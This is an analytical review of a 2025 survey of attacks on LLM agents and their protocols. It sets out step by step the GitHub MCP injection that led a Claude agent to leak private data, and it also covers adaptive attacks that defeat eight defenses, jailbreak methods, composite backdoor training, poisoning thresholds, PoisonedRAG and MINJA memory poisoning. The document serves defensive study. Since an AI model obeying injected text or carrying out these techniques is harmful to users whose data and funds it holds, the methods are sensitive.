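# The Ferrag et al. survey of threats to AI agents and the protocols that connect them

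## What the survey covers and how it sorts attacks

In the survey *From Prompt Injections to Protocol Exploits* (2025), Ferrag, Tihanyi and colleagues catalogue more than thirty attacks on AI agents that run on large language models (LLMs), and on the standards that link those agents to tools and to one another. They gathered results that other research groups had published between 2020 and 2025, and ran no attacks themselves. They sorted the attacks into four families and included an entry on defenses for each attack.

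### Agents, tools and protocols

An LLM on its own only produces text. An LLM agent is a program in which such a model chooses and carries out actions through tools, often over many steps. It does this through function calling, which arrived in structured form in 2023. The program around the model supplies a list of functions, each with a name, a description and the inputs it needs. To use one, the model produces a short machine-readable request instead of an ordinary answer, such as a request to search a software project's bug reports for the word "crash". The program runs the search and adds the result to the text the model is working from. The model then makes another request or answers the user. Many of the problems with agents arise because the tool's output, no matter who wrote it, enters the same stream of text as the user's instructions.

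At first, developers had to write separate code to connect agents to each service. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) replaces that code with a common standard for finding and calling external tools and data sources. A host application, such as a code editor, runs one MCP client for each server it connects to. Each server offers a few capabilities, such as a database query or a document lookup, and the agent can request a list of them.

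Agent2Agent (A2A) connects agents to other agents. An agent publishes an Agent Card, a file that describes its identity and skills. A second agent reads the card, sends a task, and receives progress updates and the finished result through ordinary web connections. Neither agent has to give the other access to its memory or tools. The Agent Network Protocol (ANP) and the Agent Communication Protocol (ACP) are two other standards for communication between agents. Version 1 of the survey has only one clause on ANP's peer-to-peer aims and does not explain ACP, although both names recur throughout its table of protocol threats.

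### The two versions

Five authors posted version 1 of the survey on 29 June 2025. Version 2, posted on 14 December 2025, added a sixth author, Abderrahmane Lakas. The peer-reviewed journal *ICT Express* accepted the survey the same year.

The biggest change announced in the newer abstract concerns the threat model, which is a statement of what an attacker can do, what the attacker wants, and which parts of a system are exposed. Ferrag, Tihanyi and colleagues (2025) now promise a mathematical formulation of it for every family, covering the attacker's capabilities and objectives and the layers of the system that the attack affects. They made a similar promise at the start of version 1 but did not really keep it. Its equations for jailbreaks only describe pairing each harmful question Qᵢ with a jailbreak prompt Jᵢ and giving the pair Tᵢ = ⟨Jᵢ, Qᵢ⟩ to the target model. Its other equations reproduce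 how the BadPrompt attack selects its triggers and the training objective of the Composite Backdoor Attack, both from the papers that introduced those attacks. Version 1 contains no definition, for any family as a whole, of what the attacker can read or alter. Readers therefore cannot use it to check whether two attacks assume the same access, which is the main purpose of a formal threat model.

The survey also reports that experts reviewed the framework and that it was matched against real incidents and public registers of software flaws, including the CVE list and the US National Vulnerability Database. The matching should help, since version 1 drew almost entirely on academic papers. The review is harder to weigh because the abstract gives no detail on who the experts were, how many took part, or whether their objections changed any category.

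### The four families

Input manipulation covers attacks that require only the ability to give the model text, images or sound. Version 1 divides it into prompt-based attacks, jailbreaks, and "adversarial and evasion" attacks. Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of its developer's or user's. In the survey's oldest example, from 2022, simple, manually written inputs made GPT-3 abandon its assigned task and print a phrase the attacker chose. Indirect prompt injection hides such text in material the agent reads while working, such as a web page or a bug report, so the attacker doesn't need to interact with the agent directly. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce content its safety training should make it refuse.

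Attacks in the model compromise family persist beyond a single query. The survey divides them into backdoors, data poisoning and memory poisoning. A backdoor is hidden behavior trained into a model that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. Poisoning means planting false or malicious material in training data, a document store or an agent's memory. Attacks often combine the two. In a 2020 experiment that the survey includes, fifty planted training examples were enough to make an opinion classifier label any text containing "James Bond" as positive, even though none of those examples mentioned the name.

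System and privacy attacks are a looser group. Version 1 splits them into four parts: extraction and privacy; federated and multi-agent systems; social engineering and data extraction; and "protocol-level" attacks. One example targets retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system answers using documents fetched from an external store. The attacker sends part of a document to the system as a question and measures how closely the answer resembles the rest. A close match suggests that the document is in the store, which can itself be a breach if the store holds medical records.

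The last family, protocol vulnerabilities, covers attacks on MCP, A2A, ANP and ACP. In discovery spoofing, for example, an attacker publishes a false Agent Card so that other agents send their tasks to an agent the attacker controls.

Ferrag and colleagues do not explain how they counted "over thirty" attacks. Version 1 has 17 table rows for input manipulation, 12 for model compromise and 7 for system and privacy attacks, for a total of 36. A separate matrix lists 14 protocol threats. "Over thirty" fits the 36 rows better than the combined total of 50. Even 36 slightly overstates the number of attacks, because one row is FedSecurity, a software kit for simulating attacks and defenses in federated learning, where many devices train a shared model without pooling their data.

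Only ten of the 36 rows describe attacks on an agent or a system of several agents, which is fewer than the title suggests. The rest cover attacks on bare language models, image generators, document-retrieval systems and, in the older entries, targets such as spam filters. For these, Version 1 usually includes a remark that the attack "could" also work on agents. That may well be right in many cases, but it is the survey's own inference, which no experiment in those rows tested.

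### Where the sorting strains

The survey places several attacks in more than one family. Under input manipulation, version 1 describes an attack on GitHub's MCP server in which a malicious bug report leads an agent to leak private code. The same attack also appears in the table for system and privacy attacks, where its category is "Prompt-Based", a subdivision of the input family. Retrieval poisoning, the planting of false documents in a RAG store, is a system and privacy attack in the abstract and a model compromise in the tables. It fits neither family well, because it changes what the model reads but not the model's weights. The survey also splits attacks on an agent's memory between families. It counts one that plants false records through ordinary queries as model compromise, and one that alters an agent's stored history to misdirect cryptocurrency payments as input manipulation.

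The protocol family overlaps the most with the other families. Separately from the 14-row matrix, version 1 lists seven kinds of attack at the MCP layer and seven at the A2A layer. Compared with the earlier chapters, nine of these fourteen are repeats. The MCP repeats are prompt injection, backdoors, jailbreak fuzzing (automated trial and error with altered prompts), data poisoning and privacy extraction; the A2A repeats are adaptive injection, context manipulation, recursive blocking and memory poisoning. Some of the repeats make sense, since an injected instruction can do more damage once MCP has given the agent a database to write to. Others are hard to justify. For example, the MCP list includes medical misinformation planted in a model's training data, which would harm a model with no tools just as much.

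The families seem to overlap because they are defined by different criteria. "Input manipulation" describes how an attacker gets in, "model compromise" describes what is damaged, "privacy" is a kind of harm, and "protocol" is a component. One attack can easily involve all four. This hardly matters to someone looking up a known technique, but it matters more to anyone who wants to count attacks or find out which parts of a system nobody has examined.

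*Talk is (Not) Cheap*, a later paper by Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues (2026), sorts attacks in a grid of four kinds of target by six kinds of technique, so it classifies what an attack hits separately from how it works. The GitHub attack and retrieval poisoning would be easier to place in this grid, because nobody has to choose between how they get in and what they damage. The grid also has room for attacks that nobody has published. Of its 507 fine-grained categories, 401 contain attacks from a pool of 932 studies and 106 come from threat modeling alone. Ferrag and colleagues filled their families from the literature, so their scheme doesn't show which dangers researchers have neglected. However, the grid covers only attacks on a model in use, so it would leave out backdoors that an attacker plants during training, which are a large part of the model compromise family.

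Sorting attacks by stage also shows where defenders can interrupt them. In *The Promptware Kill Chain*, Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026) argue that prompt injection has grown from an isolated trick with inputs into "promptware", a multistep attack that resembles malware. "Kill chain" is a security term for the ordered steps of an attack, each of which gives the defender a chance to stop it. In the GitHub case, the agent reads an outsider's text, fetches private data, and then publishes that data where the outsider can see it. Under the four families, this is one prompt-based attack, and the natural response is to look for a better input filter. But the attack can also be stopped at the second or third step, if the agent lacks permission to read the private data or to publish it.

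A third option is to start from the features of a protocol. Microsoft (2026) added an entry for abuse of MCP and plugins to its taxonomy of the ways agentic AI systems fail, because the original taxonomy predated standardization around those protocols. The entry includes poisoned tool descriptions, instructions injected from the server's side, and a malicious server that overrides the behavior of trusted ones. The override is possible only because an agent can connect to several servers at once. Version 1's matrix has a general row for supply-chain and metadata poisoning, which probably covers poisoned descriptions, but no row for one server overriding another. Half of its rows apply to all four protocols, and these threats, such as interception or flooding with requests, would look much the same in most networked software.

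### How to read the tables

Attack success rate is the share of attempts in a given test in which the attack reaches its goal. Version 1 opens with a table of eight such rates, from "at least 50%" to 100%, but they are not comparable and so do not rank the attacks. The 50% is a minimum that attackers exceeded against each of eight defenses, using adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defense they have to beat. The 93% for an attack on phone-operating agents is a maximum, from a test that combined two weaknesses. The 92% for a jailbreak method applies to GPT-3.5, a model several generations old. An attack that succeeds 50% of the time against a defended agent may be more worrying than one that succeeds every time against a small, undefended model.

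None of the eight rates in the same table measures an attack on a protocol, although Ferrag and colleagues present them as evidence of weakness to "input manipulation and protocol exploits". Five of the rates fall under input manipulation and three under model compromise.

The column headed "Defense Proposed" needs the most care. In nine of the 36 rows, the entry is a piece of the attack.

| Attack | Entry under "Defense Proposed" | What the entry refers to |
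| --- | --- | --- |
| AutoDAN | Hierarchical genetic algorithm | The search that breeds jailbreak prompts |
| GPTFuzz | Judgment model | The part that picks out successful jailbreaks for reuse |
| JailFuzzer | Guided mutation and oracle evaluation | The parts that write and score prompts against image generators |
| advICL | Transferable-advICL | A version of the attack that works on new inputs |
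| Active Environment Injection Attack | AEIA-MN framework | The attack scheme for phone-operating agents |
| BadPrompt | Trigger generation and optimization | The method for choosing the backdoor's trigger |
| Composite Backdoor Attack | Multi-trigger embedding, negative samples | The training recipe that keeps the backdoor quiet until every trigger is present |
| DemonAgent | Dynamic encryption and fragment merging | The disguise that hides the backdoor from audits |
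| MINJA | Progressive shortening | The step that trims the attacker's guidance text as false memories build up |

Some of these can be read charitably, since developers can run a tool like GPTFuzz against their own models to find weaknesses before anyone else does, as version 1 recommends. That reading doesn't fit DemonAgent, whose encryption is meant to defeat inspection. In the MINJA row, Ferrag et al. note that its inventors proposed no direct defense. Two more rows, for FedSecurity and GAP, mix attack and defense. FedSecurity has a module for each, and GAP generates jailbreaks that were used to train a detector.

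Of the remaining 25 rows, ten contain only a warning or a call for better protection. Four report tests of existing defenses, which mostly failed, and one considers how much speed is lost by hiding a leak in network traffic. The other ten name an actual countermeasure, but one of these looks like a mistake, since the survey's text credits that defense, a correction for the position of documents in the prompt, to a different study. So the column appears to offer 36 defenses but has about ten, and its entries do not show how well those ten would withstand an adaptive attack. Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues (2025) avoid this problem in their survey of more than 150 papers on agent security by putting threats and defenses in separate divisions, so that an attack without a remedy does not leave a cell to fill.

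## Attacks through what an agent reads

Indirect prompt injection works because a tool's results enter the same stream of text as the user's instructions. Zhan, Fang and colleagues express this in notation in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (2025). The user gives an instruction Iᵤ, and a tool's result contains an attacker's instruction Iₐ. The model M receives both in a single input, Prompt(Iᵤ, Iₐ), and outputs M(Prompt(Iᵤ, Iₐ)). The attack succeeds if that output contains a call to the tool the attacker wanted.

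Developers can put markers around the tool's result to show where outside material begins and ends. But the markers are text too, and the model has only a learned tendency to follow them. Database software can send a command separately from its data, so that the data never runs as a command, but language models have no such second channel.

An agent also can't ignore every instruction it reads. A programmer who asks an agent to fix a bug described in a report wants it to act on what the report says. The agent has to distinguish requests that serve the user's purpose from those that don't, and an attacker can make the two look very similar.

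### How a bug report leaked private data

The security company Invariant Labs published its attack on GitHub's MCP server, *GitHub MCP Exploited*, on 26 May 2025. In version 1 of their survey, Ferrag and colleagues date it to 2024, a year too early. The company calls this kind of attack a "toxic agent flow", meaning that an injected instruction sets off a harmful sequence of tool calls. The demonstration used an account with one public repository (a project's store of code and documents) and several private ones. It went as follows:

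1. The attacker opens an issue, GitHub's term for a bug report or request, in the public repository. GitHub's ordinary rules allow outsiders to do this. The issue praised the project, complained that its author was too little known, and asked for a new chapter based on the README files in all of the author's repositories.
2. The owner asks the agent to look at the open issues in the public repository.
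3. The agent fetches the issues through the MCP server, and the attacker's text joins the owner's request in the model's input.
4. The agent follows the attacker's text and reads the private repositories.
5. The agent puts what it found into a pull request, which is a proposed change to a project. Because the project is public, anyone can read the pull request.

The leaked material included the names of private repositories and the owner's salary and plan to move to South America. The agent was Claude Desktop running Claude 4 Opus, then a new model with extensive safety training. Claude Desktop asks the user to approve each tool call by default, but Invariant Labs point out that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching.

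No component malfunctioned. Heise's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* explains that the agent could reach the private data because the server used the user's own account. Removing the agent's permission either to read the private data or to publish it could have stopped the attack. Removing read access was the better option, because the agent doesn't need it to look through public issues but may need to propose changes in the public repository if the owner wants help with bugs.

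In a commentary also titled *GitHub MCP Exploited*, Willison calls the general pattern a "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to malicious instructions, and a way to send information out. Removing any one of these prevents the theft.

Invariant Labs recommends limiting an agent to the repositories it needs. It also offers a more flexible rule that allows one repository per session. A program outside the model compares the repository named in each tool call with the one in an earlier call, and blocks the call if they differ. In the demonstration, this would have stopped the agent at step 4, however persuasive the issue was. The company sells software that enforces such rules, so it has an interest in recommending them, but the logic is easy to check. The rule also prevents the agent from doing legitimate work that spans two repositories.

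GitHub (2025) later added a narrower safeguard that scans tool calls involving public repositories for secrets such as access tokens, the strings of characters that programs use in place of passwords. This prevents one common and damaging kind of leak. It probably wouldn't have caught the leak in the demonstration, because a salary or a plan to emigrate doesn't look like a credential.

### Eight defenses against an informed attacker

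The GitHub demonstration shows that an injection can work, but not how often. Zhan and colleagues measured success rates on 100 cases from InjecAgent, a test set for indirect injection. The injected text instructed the agent to take a directly harmful action, such as making a payment, in half of the cases, and to fetch private data and send it to the attacker in the rest. They tested two agents, built on the small open models Vicuna-7B and Llama3-8B, and designed an attack against each of eight defenses.

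| Defense | What it does | How the attack got past it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trained detector | A classifier flags tool results that contain injections | The attacker's added text also lowers the classifier's score |
| Model as detector | A language model answers yes or no to whether a result contains an injection | The added text also makes "no" more likely |
| Perplexity filter | Flags text that a language model rates as improbable | A different search method produces more natural text |
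| Warning | The prompt tells the model to ignore outside commands | The search runs with the warning in place |
| Delimiters | Markers surround the tool's result | The search runs with the markers in place |
| Sandwich | The user's request appears again after the tool's result | The search runs with the repeated request in place |
| Paraphrasing | A model rewrites outside text before the agent reads it | A second added string makes the rewriting model reproduce the first |
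| Adversarial fine-tuning | Further training on injections paired with correct responses | The search runs against the retrained model |

Most of these attacks add a string S to the injected instruction. A search program changes S piece by piece to raise the probability that the model will begin its answer with a call to the attacker's tool. To evade a detector as well, the program minimizes a weighted sum, αL_attack + (1 − α)L_detect. L_attack is high when the agent does not follow the injected instruction, and L_detect is high when the detector flags the text.

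Without any defense, 56% of plain injections succeeded against the Vicuna agent and 9% against the Llama agent. The defenses mostly lowered these rates, and adversarial fine-tuning brought Vicuna's down to 12%. The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 50% of the time against every defense on both agents, though two of the eight defenses didn't apply to the Llama agent. The trained detector caught 61% of the plain injections against Vicuna but only 1% of the adapted ones.

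The survey's summary doesn't mention that the attacker had full access to the agent's model, defenses and prompts. Outsiders usually can't run this kind of search directly on a commercial model, because its weights are secret. Zhan and colleagues also tested each defense alone, and a combination might work better. So "over 50%" is a poor estimate of the risk to a commercial agent. The results are better evidence that defenses need to be tested against attackers who adapt to them, since one defense that had cut the attack success rate to 12% offered little protection once the attacker took it into account.

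Adaptive attacks against the defended Vicuna agent succeeded 90% of the time on average when one harmful action was enough, but 68% when the agent had to fetch data and then send it. The added string steered only the agent's first action.

### Cryptocurrency agents and phone agents

In *Real AI Agents with Fake Memories* (2025), Patlan, Sheng and colleagues studied agents that handle cryptocurrency, beginning with those built on the ElizaOS framework. They connected an agent to an account on the social network X, posted a reply asking it to transfer 0.001 ether, and received the money. Wrapping outside text in data tags and telling the model not to obey anything inside them stopped this simple attack.

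They then built CrAIBench, which has 135 multi-step tasks with 564 attack cases and 31 single-step tasks with 121 attack cases. The attacks arrive either in a tool's result or in the agent's stored memory, which a later section covers. Prompt-based defenses were ineffective only against the attacks through memory, although the survey reports that they were ineffective on the benchmark as a whole. Warnings and requests for confirmation substantially reduced injections through tool results, and the success rate of those injections against Claude Sonnet 3.7 was close to zero. Planted memories still worked 55.1% of the time against the most advanced reasoning model tested.

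Fine-tuning helped far more with planted memories. Patlan and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct, an open model, on 2,199 blockchain requests with memory attacks added and 3,000 harmless requests. On the single-step tasks, the attack success rate fell from 85.1% to 1.7%, and the model became slightly better at its ordinary work. But the test used a fixed set of attacks, so it doesn't show how often an informed attacker would succeed. The comparable figure from Zhan and colleagues is the 12% that fine-tuning achieved before the attacker adapted.

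The survey's figure of 93% for Active Environment Injection comes from *Evaluating the Robustness of Multimodal Agents Against Active Environmental Injection Attacks* (2025), in which Chen, Hu and colleagues attacked agents that operate Android phones. They sent a text message that appeared as a notification on the screen the agent was reading. In the message, they instructed the agent to believe that its task was finished.

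An attacker can also use the notification to exploit the models' delay in acting. The models took about 3 to 12 seconds on average to choose an action after looking at the screen, and a notification took about 1.2 seconds to arrive. A tap meant for a button could therefore land on a notification that had just covered it.

Chen and colleagues ran 61 easy tasks from the AndroidWorld benchmark. The 93% was for an agent using the model GLM-4V-Plus, when they combined the message with the delay. That agent completed only 13% of its tasks without an attack, so there was little to disrupt, and the result for GPT-4o is more informative. The combined attack affected GPT-4o in 72% of tasks and cut its completion rate from 61% to 20%. A warning to ignore irrelevant notifications barely helped. Under the misleading message alone, GPT-4o completed 39% of tasks without the warning and 40% with it.

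These attacks made agents stop early or tap the wrong thing, which is less harmful than stealing data or money. *GhostEI-Bench* (2025), a later benchmark for phone agents, says such studies showed that the danger is real but often tested one risk in isolation.

### How jailbreaks differ

*Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (2023) defines jailbreaking as getting a model to do or say unintended things, which is broad enough to nearly include prompt injection. A more useful way to distinguish them is by whose wishes the attack defeats. In a typical jailbreak, the user wants something the model's developer trained it to refuse. In an indirect injection, the user is the victim, and the request may be quite ordinary. Writing a chapter about a project's author would have been reasonable if the owner had asked for it. Training a model to refuse harmful requests therefore gives limited protection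 against injection.

The survey's main jailbreak result concerns compositional instructions, which wrap a harmful request inside a harmless task such as writing fiction. Ferrag and colleagues report that these attacks have success rates of 95% or more, and that a defense that looks for the underlying intent cuts success by over 74%. If the starting rate is 95%, roughly 21% of attacks would still work if the cut is in percentage points, or roughly 25% if it is proportional.

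The figures vary more in the earlier version of the study, *Prompt Packer* (2023) by Jiang, Chen and Tang. The 95% applies to sets of questions for assessing safety. On openly harmful prompts, the rates were above 83% for GPT-4 and above 91% for ChatGPT. The method retried each prompt until ChatGPT judged an answer harmful or a limit was reached. ChatGPT also scored the final results, so the rates would be inflated if it was too quick to call answers harmful.

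Many-shot prompting fills a long input with examples of a model complying with harmful requests. According to Ferrag and colleagues, its effectiveness follows a power law and keeps growing up to several hundred examples. In a power law, each doubling of the number of examples changes the effect by the same factor, so an attacker can predict roughly how much more effective a longer prompt will be. Models that accept longer inputs leave room for more examples.

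Other researchers have automated the search for jailbreaks. GPTFuzz succeeded more than 90% of the time across several models, and GAP reached 92% on GPT-3.5 with 54% of the queries that earlier methods needed. This work also matters for agents, because Zhan and colleagues built their adaptive injections from search methods invented for jailbreaking.

### Newer models and repeated attempts

The models in these experiments are too old to represent the best available systems. GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 2, Llama3-8B, Vicuna, GLM-4V-Plus, Claude Sonnet 3.5 and 3.7, and Claude 4 Opus all predate Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) and the model in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026). A system card is a developer's published report on a model's tests.

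Recent system cards show much lower rates in some settings. According to the Fable 5 card, as quoted by the digital agency Digital Applied (2026), adaptive injections succeeded 0.41% of the time in coding, compared with 2.09% for the older Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5, introduced alongside Fable 5, had the best result so far on an injection benchmark by an outside company, Gray Swan, but was broadly comparable to Opus 4.8 across Anthropic's tests of malicious attacks on agents. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes low failure rates for GPT-5.6 when attacks come directly through chat, and higher ones when they come through tools and outside content.

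Low success rates can be misleading because an attacker can try again, and posting 100 malicious issues or web pages takes little effort. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, independently of the others, the chance that all 100 fail is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the chance of at least one success is about 63%.

It matters whether a published attack success rate is measured per attempt or per scenario. The coding test for Fable 5 allowed 200 attempts per scenario. If the 0.41% rate is the share of single attempts that succeed, then by the same arithmetic, at least one of 200 independent attempts would succeed about 56% of the time. If it is the share of scenarios in which an attack succeeded within 200 attempts, the model is far safer.

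Real attempts are not independent, however. VentureBeat quotes February 2026 figures for Claude Opus 4.6 working through a graphical interface. A single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the chance of at least one success reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. Independent attempts would have reached that level after eight. Presumably some scenarios were easy to break while others withstood nearly every attempt. Additional safeguards lowered the chance at 200 attempts to 57.1%, which is still very high for an agent with access to anything valuable.

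### Filtering text or limiting its effects

Ferrag and colleagues acknowledge that current defenses rely too much on fixed rules and fail against attackers who adapt. They propose better input sanitization and filtering, adversarial training with continuous red-teaming (having testers or programs attack a system to find its weaknesses), and formal guarantees of robustness.

Sanitization is much better suited to attacks with a recognizable form, such as database commands hidden in a prompt, than to the GitHub issue, which contained an ordinary request in ordinary English. Filters have a similar difficulty, and Invariant Labs found that many off-the-shelf injection detectors missed their attack. Adversarial training reduces attack success rates and may explain part of the improvement in newer models, but attackers can still look for inputs that the training didn't cover. Continuous red-teaming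 helps to find those inputs sooner but can't show that none remain.

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues used automated search and human testers to attack twelve published defenses against jailbreaks and injections. They beat most of the defenses more than 90% of the time, although the original papers for most of them had reported attack success rates near zero. Zhan and colleagues had found the same pattern in a narrower range of defenses.

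Formal guarantees are the most promising of the survey's remedies, but the survey proposes proving the wrong thing, that sanitizers and filters are correct. Such a proof would need an exact definition of a malicious instruction, and whether an instruction is malicious depends on what the user wants. A rule such as "this agent may open only one repository per session" needs no such definition, and ordinary software can enforce it by checking the tool calls, even if an attack has completely fooled the model.

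Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues developed this approach in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). In their system, CaMeL, one model sees only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. A second model reads the untrusted material but can't call any tools. The system tracks where each piece of data came from and checks before each tool call whether the tool may receive that data. If the owner asked CaMeL to summarize the open issues, the program would contain steps for fetching and summarizing them. A malicious issue could distort the summary, but it couldn't add a step that opens a private repository.

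This protection makes the agent somewhat less useful. In the revised version of the paper, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents, compared with 84% for an undefended system. Somebody also has to write the rules about where data may go. The design is best suited to tasks where the user's request determines the steps in advance. It is less suited to cases where an owner tells an agent to do whatever people request in the open issues, because the steps then depend on text that outsiders wrote.

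## Attacks on model weights, memory and private data

An indirect prompt injection usually stops working when the agent's session ends. For a longer effect, an attacker has to alter the model's weights, a document store the agent consults, or the agent's own memory. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, likewise separate attacks that end with the session from those that carry over. The target affects who can attack and how hard the damage is to repair. Anyone who can edit a public wiki may be able to poison a store that copies it, and the store's owner can fix the problem by deleting a page. Changing the weights requires some influence over training, and a developer can't simply delete one behavior from a trained model.

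### Backdoors in the weights

The Composite Backdoor Attack splits its trigger across different parts of the prompt, so that users are unlikely to set it off by accident. Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Composite Backdoor Attacks Against Large Language Models*, assume that the attacker trains the model and then offers it to others. In one test, the model had to name the emotion in a short message. The attacker wanted it to answer "joy" whenever the instruction contained the word "instantly" and the message contained "frankly", regardless of the message's actual emotion.

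Training looks for the weights w that minimize a sum of three average losses:

E[ℓ(M(w, p), s)] + E[ℓ(M(w, p₊), s₊)] + E[ℓ(M(w, p₋), s)]

Here M(w, p) is the model's output for prompt p, and the loss ℓ is high when that output differs from the answer in the training data.

- The clean term pairs ordinary prompts p with correct answers s. It keeps the model accurate, so that people adopt it and ordinary tests find nothing wrong.
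- The term with p₊ pairs prompts that contain every trigger word with the attacker's answer s₊. This creates the backdoor.
- The term with p₋ pairs prompts that contain only some of the trigger words with the correct answer s. Without it, the model tends to treat a single trigger word as enough.

A prompt with n components and one trigger word for each has 2ⁿ − 2 combinations that include some but not all of the trigger words, or two when n = 2. After training on those two, the model still answered "joy" when both words appeared in the same component, so Huang and colleagues added samples with the words in the wrong places.

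With 3% of samples poisoned, the attack on LLaMA-7B had a 100% success rate. Incomplete or misplaced triggers set it off in at most 2.06% of cases. A model without the backdoor wrongly answered "joy" in 2.2% to 3.0% of the same cases, so false triggers were no more common than ordinary mistakes. The backdoored model's accuracy on clean messages was about one percentage point higher than that of the model without the backdoor.

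The 3% figure covers only the samples with every trigger in place. The training data also included five sets of samples with missing or misplaced triggers, each as large as the fully triggered set, so the attacker's additions came to about 18% of the original dataset. The larger total would matter to an outsider trying to slip samples into someone else's data, though hardly to an attacker who runs the training.

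Screening the prompts did little to stop the attack. One method, which removes words that make a text less probable, caught none of the triggers in instructions and 12.1% of those in messages. Another, based on the model's attention scores, left the attack's success rate above 95%. DemonAgent applies the same divided-trigger idea to agents and also encrypts the pieces to hide them from safety audits.

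### Poisoned training data

Outsiders can affect the weights too, by publishing text that a developer later collects for training. Alber and colleagues (2025) simulated this with The Pile, a large public collection of training text. They replaced 0.001% of its tokens, the word fragments that models process, with medical misinformation. Harmful completions rose by 4.8%, according to the review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*. NYU Langone, the hospital system where the team works, says standard benchmarks didn't reveal the poisoned models.

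Alber and colleagues also built a screen that compares a model's answers with a biomedical knowledge graph, a database of established relations between things such as drugs and diseases. It caught 91.9% of harmful outputs, but nearly one in five of the answers it flagged was harmless (81.3% precision). The screen does not remove the misinformation from the weights, and it can only check claims that the database covers.

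An attacker may need a roughly fixed number of poisoned documents rather than a fixed percentage of the training data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, giving the larger models proportionally more text. To teach the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, they added 100, 250 or 500 documents in which the phrase came just before random tokens. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

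An attacker therefore doesn't need more documents just because developers train on more data. This is less clear for medical misinformation. Ordinary text won't contain an invented trigger phrase, so nothing else in the training data contradicts the poisoned documents. But many true claims contradict a false claim about a common drug, and a larger dataset would probably contain more of them.

More complicated backdoors may also need more samples. In tests by Huang and colleagues, LLaMA-7B needed 3% of the dataset to be poisoned for the backdoor to work reliably, while the 13-billion and 30-billion-parameter versions needed 5% and 10% of the same dataset. Souly and colleagues leave open whether the number of samples needed grows with the complexity of the behavior. They also didn't test whether a backdoor planted in early training survives the safety training that follows. In a separate experiment,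 further training on clean data gradually weakened a backdoor that switched the output from English to German.

Their fine-tuning tests are closer to an attack that would worry a developer. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. The attack's success rate again depended mainly on the number of poisoned samples, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 samples to 100,000.

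### False documents in a store

With retrieval-augmented generation, an attacker can change a model's answers without touching its weights. A retriever selects the few documents most similar to the user's question, and the program adds them to the prompt. In PoisonedRAG, Zou and colleagues (2024) write false documents that suit both the retriever and the model. Ferrag and colleagues illustrate the attack with a question about OpenAI:

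1. The attacker chooses the question "Who is OpenAI's CEO?" and the false answer "Tim Cook".
2. The attacker writes a text stating that Tim Cook has led OpenAI since 2024, and gets it into the store.
3. A user asks the question, and the retriever selects the text because it closely matches.
4. The model relies on the text, as its designers intended, and answers "Tim Cook".

According to the survey, five such texts in a store of millions gave a 90% success rate. The size of the store offers little protection because most of its documents are unrelated to the question. If the retriever selects five documents, five well-matched false ones can take every place. However, the attacker has to choose the question in advance and write new texts for each question.

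Yang and colleagues give quite different figures for PoisonedRAG, reporting a 70% success rate after poisoning 0.1% of the store. In a store of a million documents, that would be 1,000 texts instead of five. The two sets of figures can't describe the same test, and the difference affects how easy the attack appears to be.

Human review of new documents might catch a crude claim about a famous executive, but it could miss subtler attacks. In another study in the survey, Zhang and colleagues (2024) made malicious documents that looked like harmless ones to a human reader. These documents misled the model in 88.33% of controlled tests and 66.67% of tests on a real application.

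### False records in an agent's memory

Some agents save each question with the reasoning that answered it, and later retrieve similar records as worked examples. *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes MINJA, in which an attacker plants false records by asking questions as an ordinary user. In one example, the agent looks up patients' medical records, and the attacker wants questions about patient A to return data about patient B.

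The attacker asks an ordinary question about A and adds a claim that A's data is now under B's name. The agent repeats the claim as the first step of its reasoning, looks up B, and saves the exchange. The attacker then asks again with less of the added text. The agent has its earlier reasoning as an example, so it needs less prompting to repeat the false step. Eventually the attacker asks only the plain question, and the agent still looks up B. The saved record then pairs a normal question about A with reasoning that leads to B, so it closely matches a doctor's later question about A.

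On average, 98.2% of attempts to plant a record succeeded, and 76.8% of later questions about the victim produced the attacker's reasoning. The second figure ranged from 57.0% for patient records in one hospital database to 98.9% for a shopping agent.

The attack depends on all users sharing one memory. Dong and colleagues defend this assumption partly by citing ChatGPT's "Improve the model for everyone" setting. That setting lets OpenAI train on conversations, but it doesn't put one user's memories into another user's chats. The assumption is more plausible for an agent shared by a hospital's staff.

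In the main MINJA tests, the agent's memory started with at most four records, though ordinary users added others during the attack. In *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026) tried MINJA on an agent that already had six correct records, two of them about the victim. They also varied how many records the agent retrieved for each question.

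| Correct records at the start | Records retrieved | Success, GPT-4o-mini | Success, Llama-3.1-8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 3 | 62% | 52.94% |
| 6 | 3 | 6.67% | 0% |
| 6 | 5 | 20% | 13.33% |
| 6 | 10 | 38% | 27.27% |

Sunil and colleagues conclude that the attack would be very difficult in a real hospital system with millions of records. That seems too optimistic, because the planted record competes only with records that resemble the question, as in PoisonedRAG, and a hospital may have few earlier questions about a particular patient.

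The attack in this retest was also weaker than the original. It used two or four attack queries instead of 15 and covered only one pair of patients. In the example Sunil and colleagues print, both attack queries still name patient B, although the original method keeps removing text until only the plain question is left. The agent retrieved records by comparing their spelling with the new question, so the extra text made the planted records less likely to come up.

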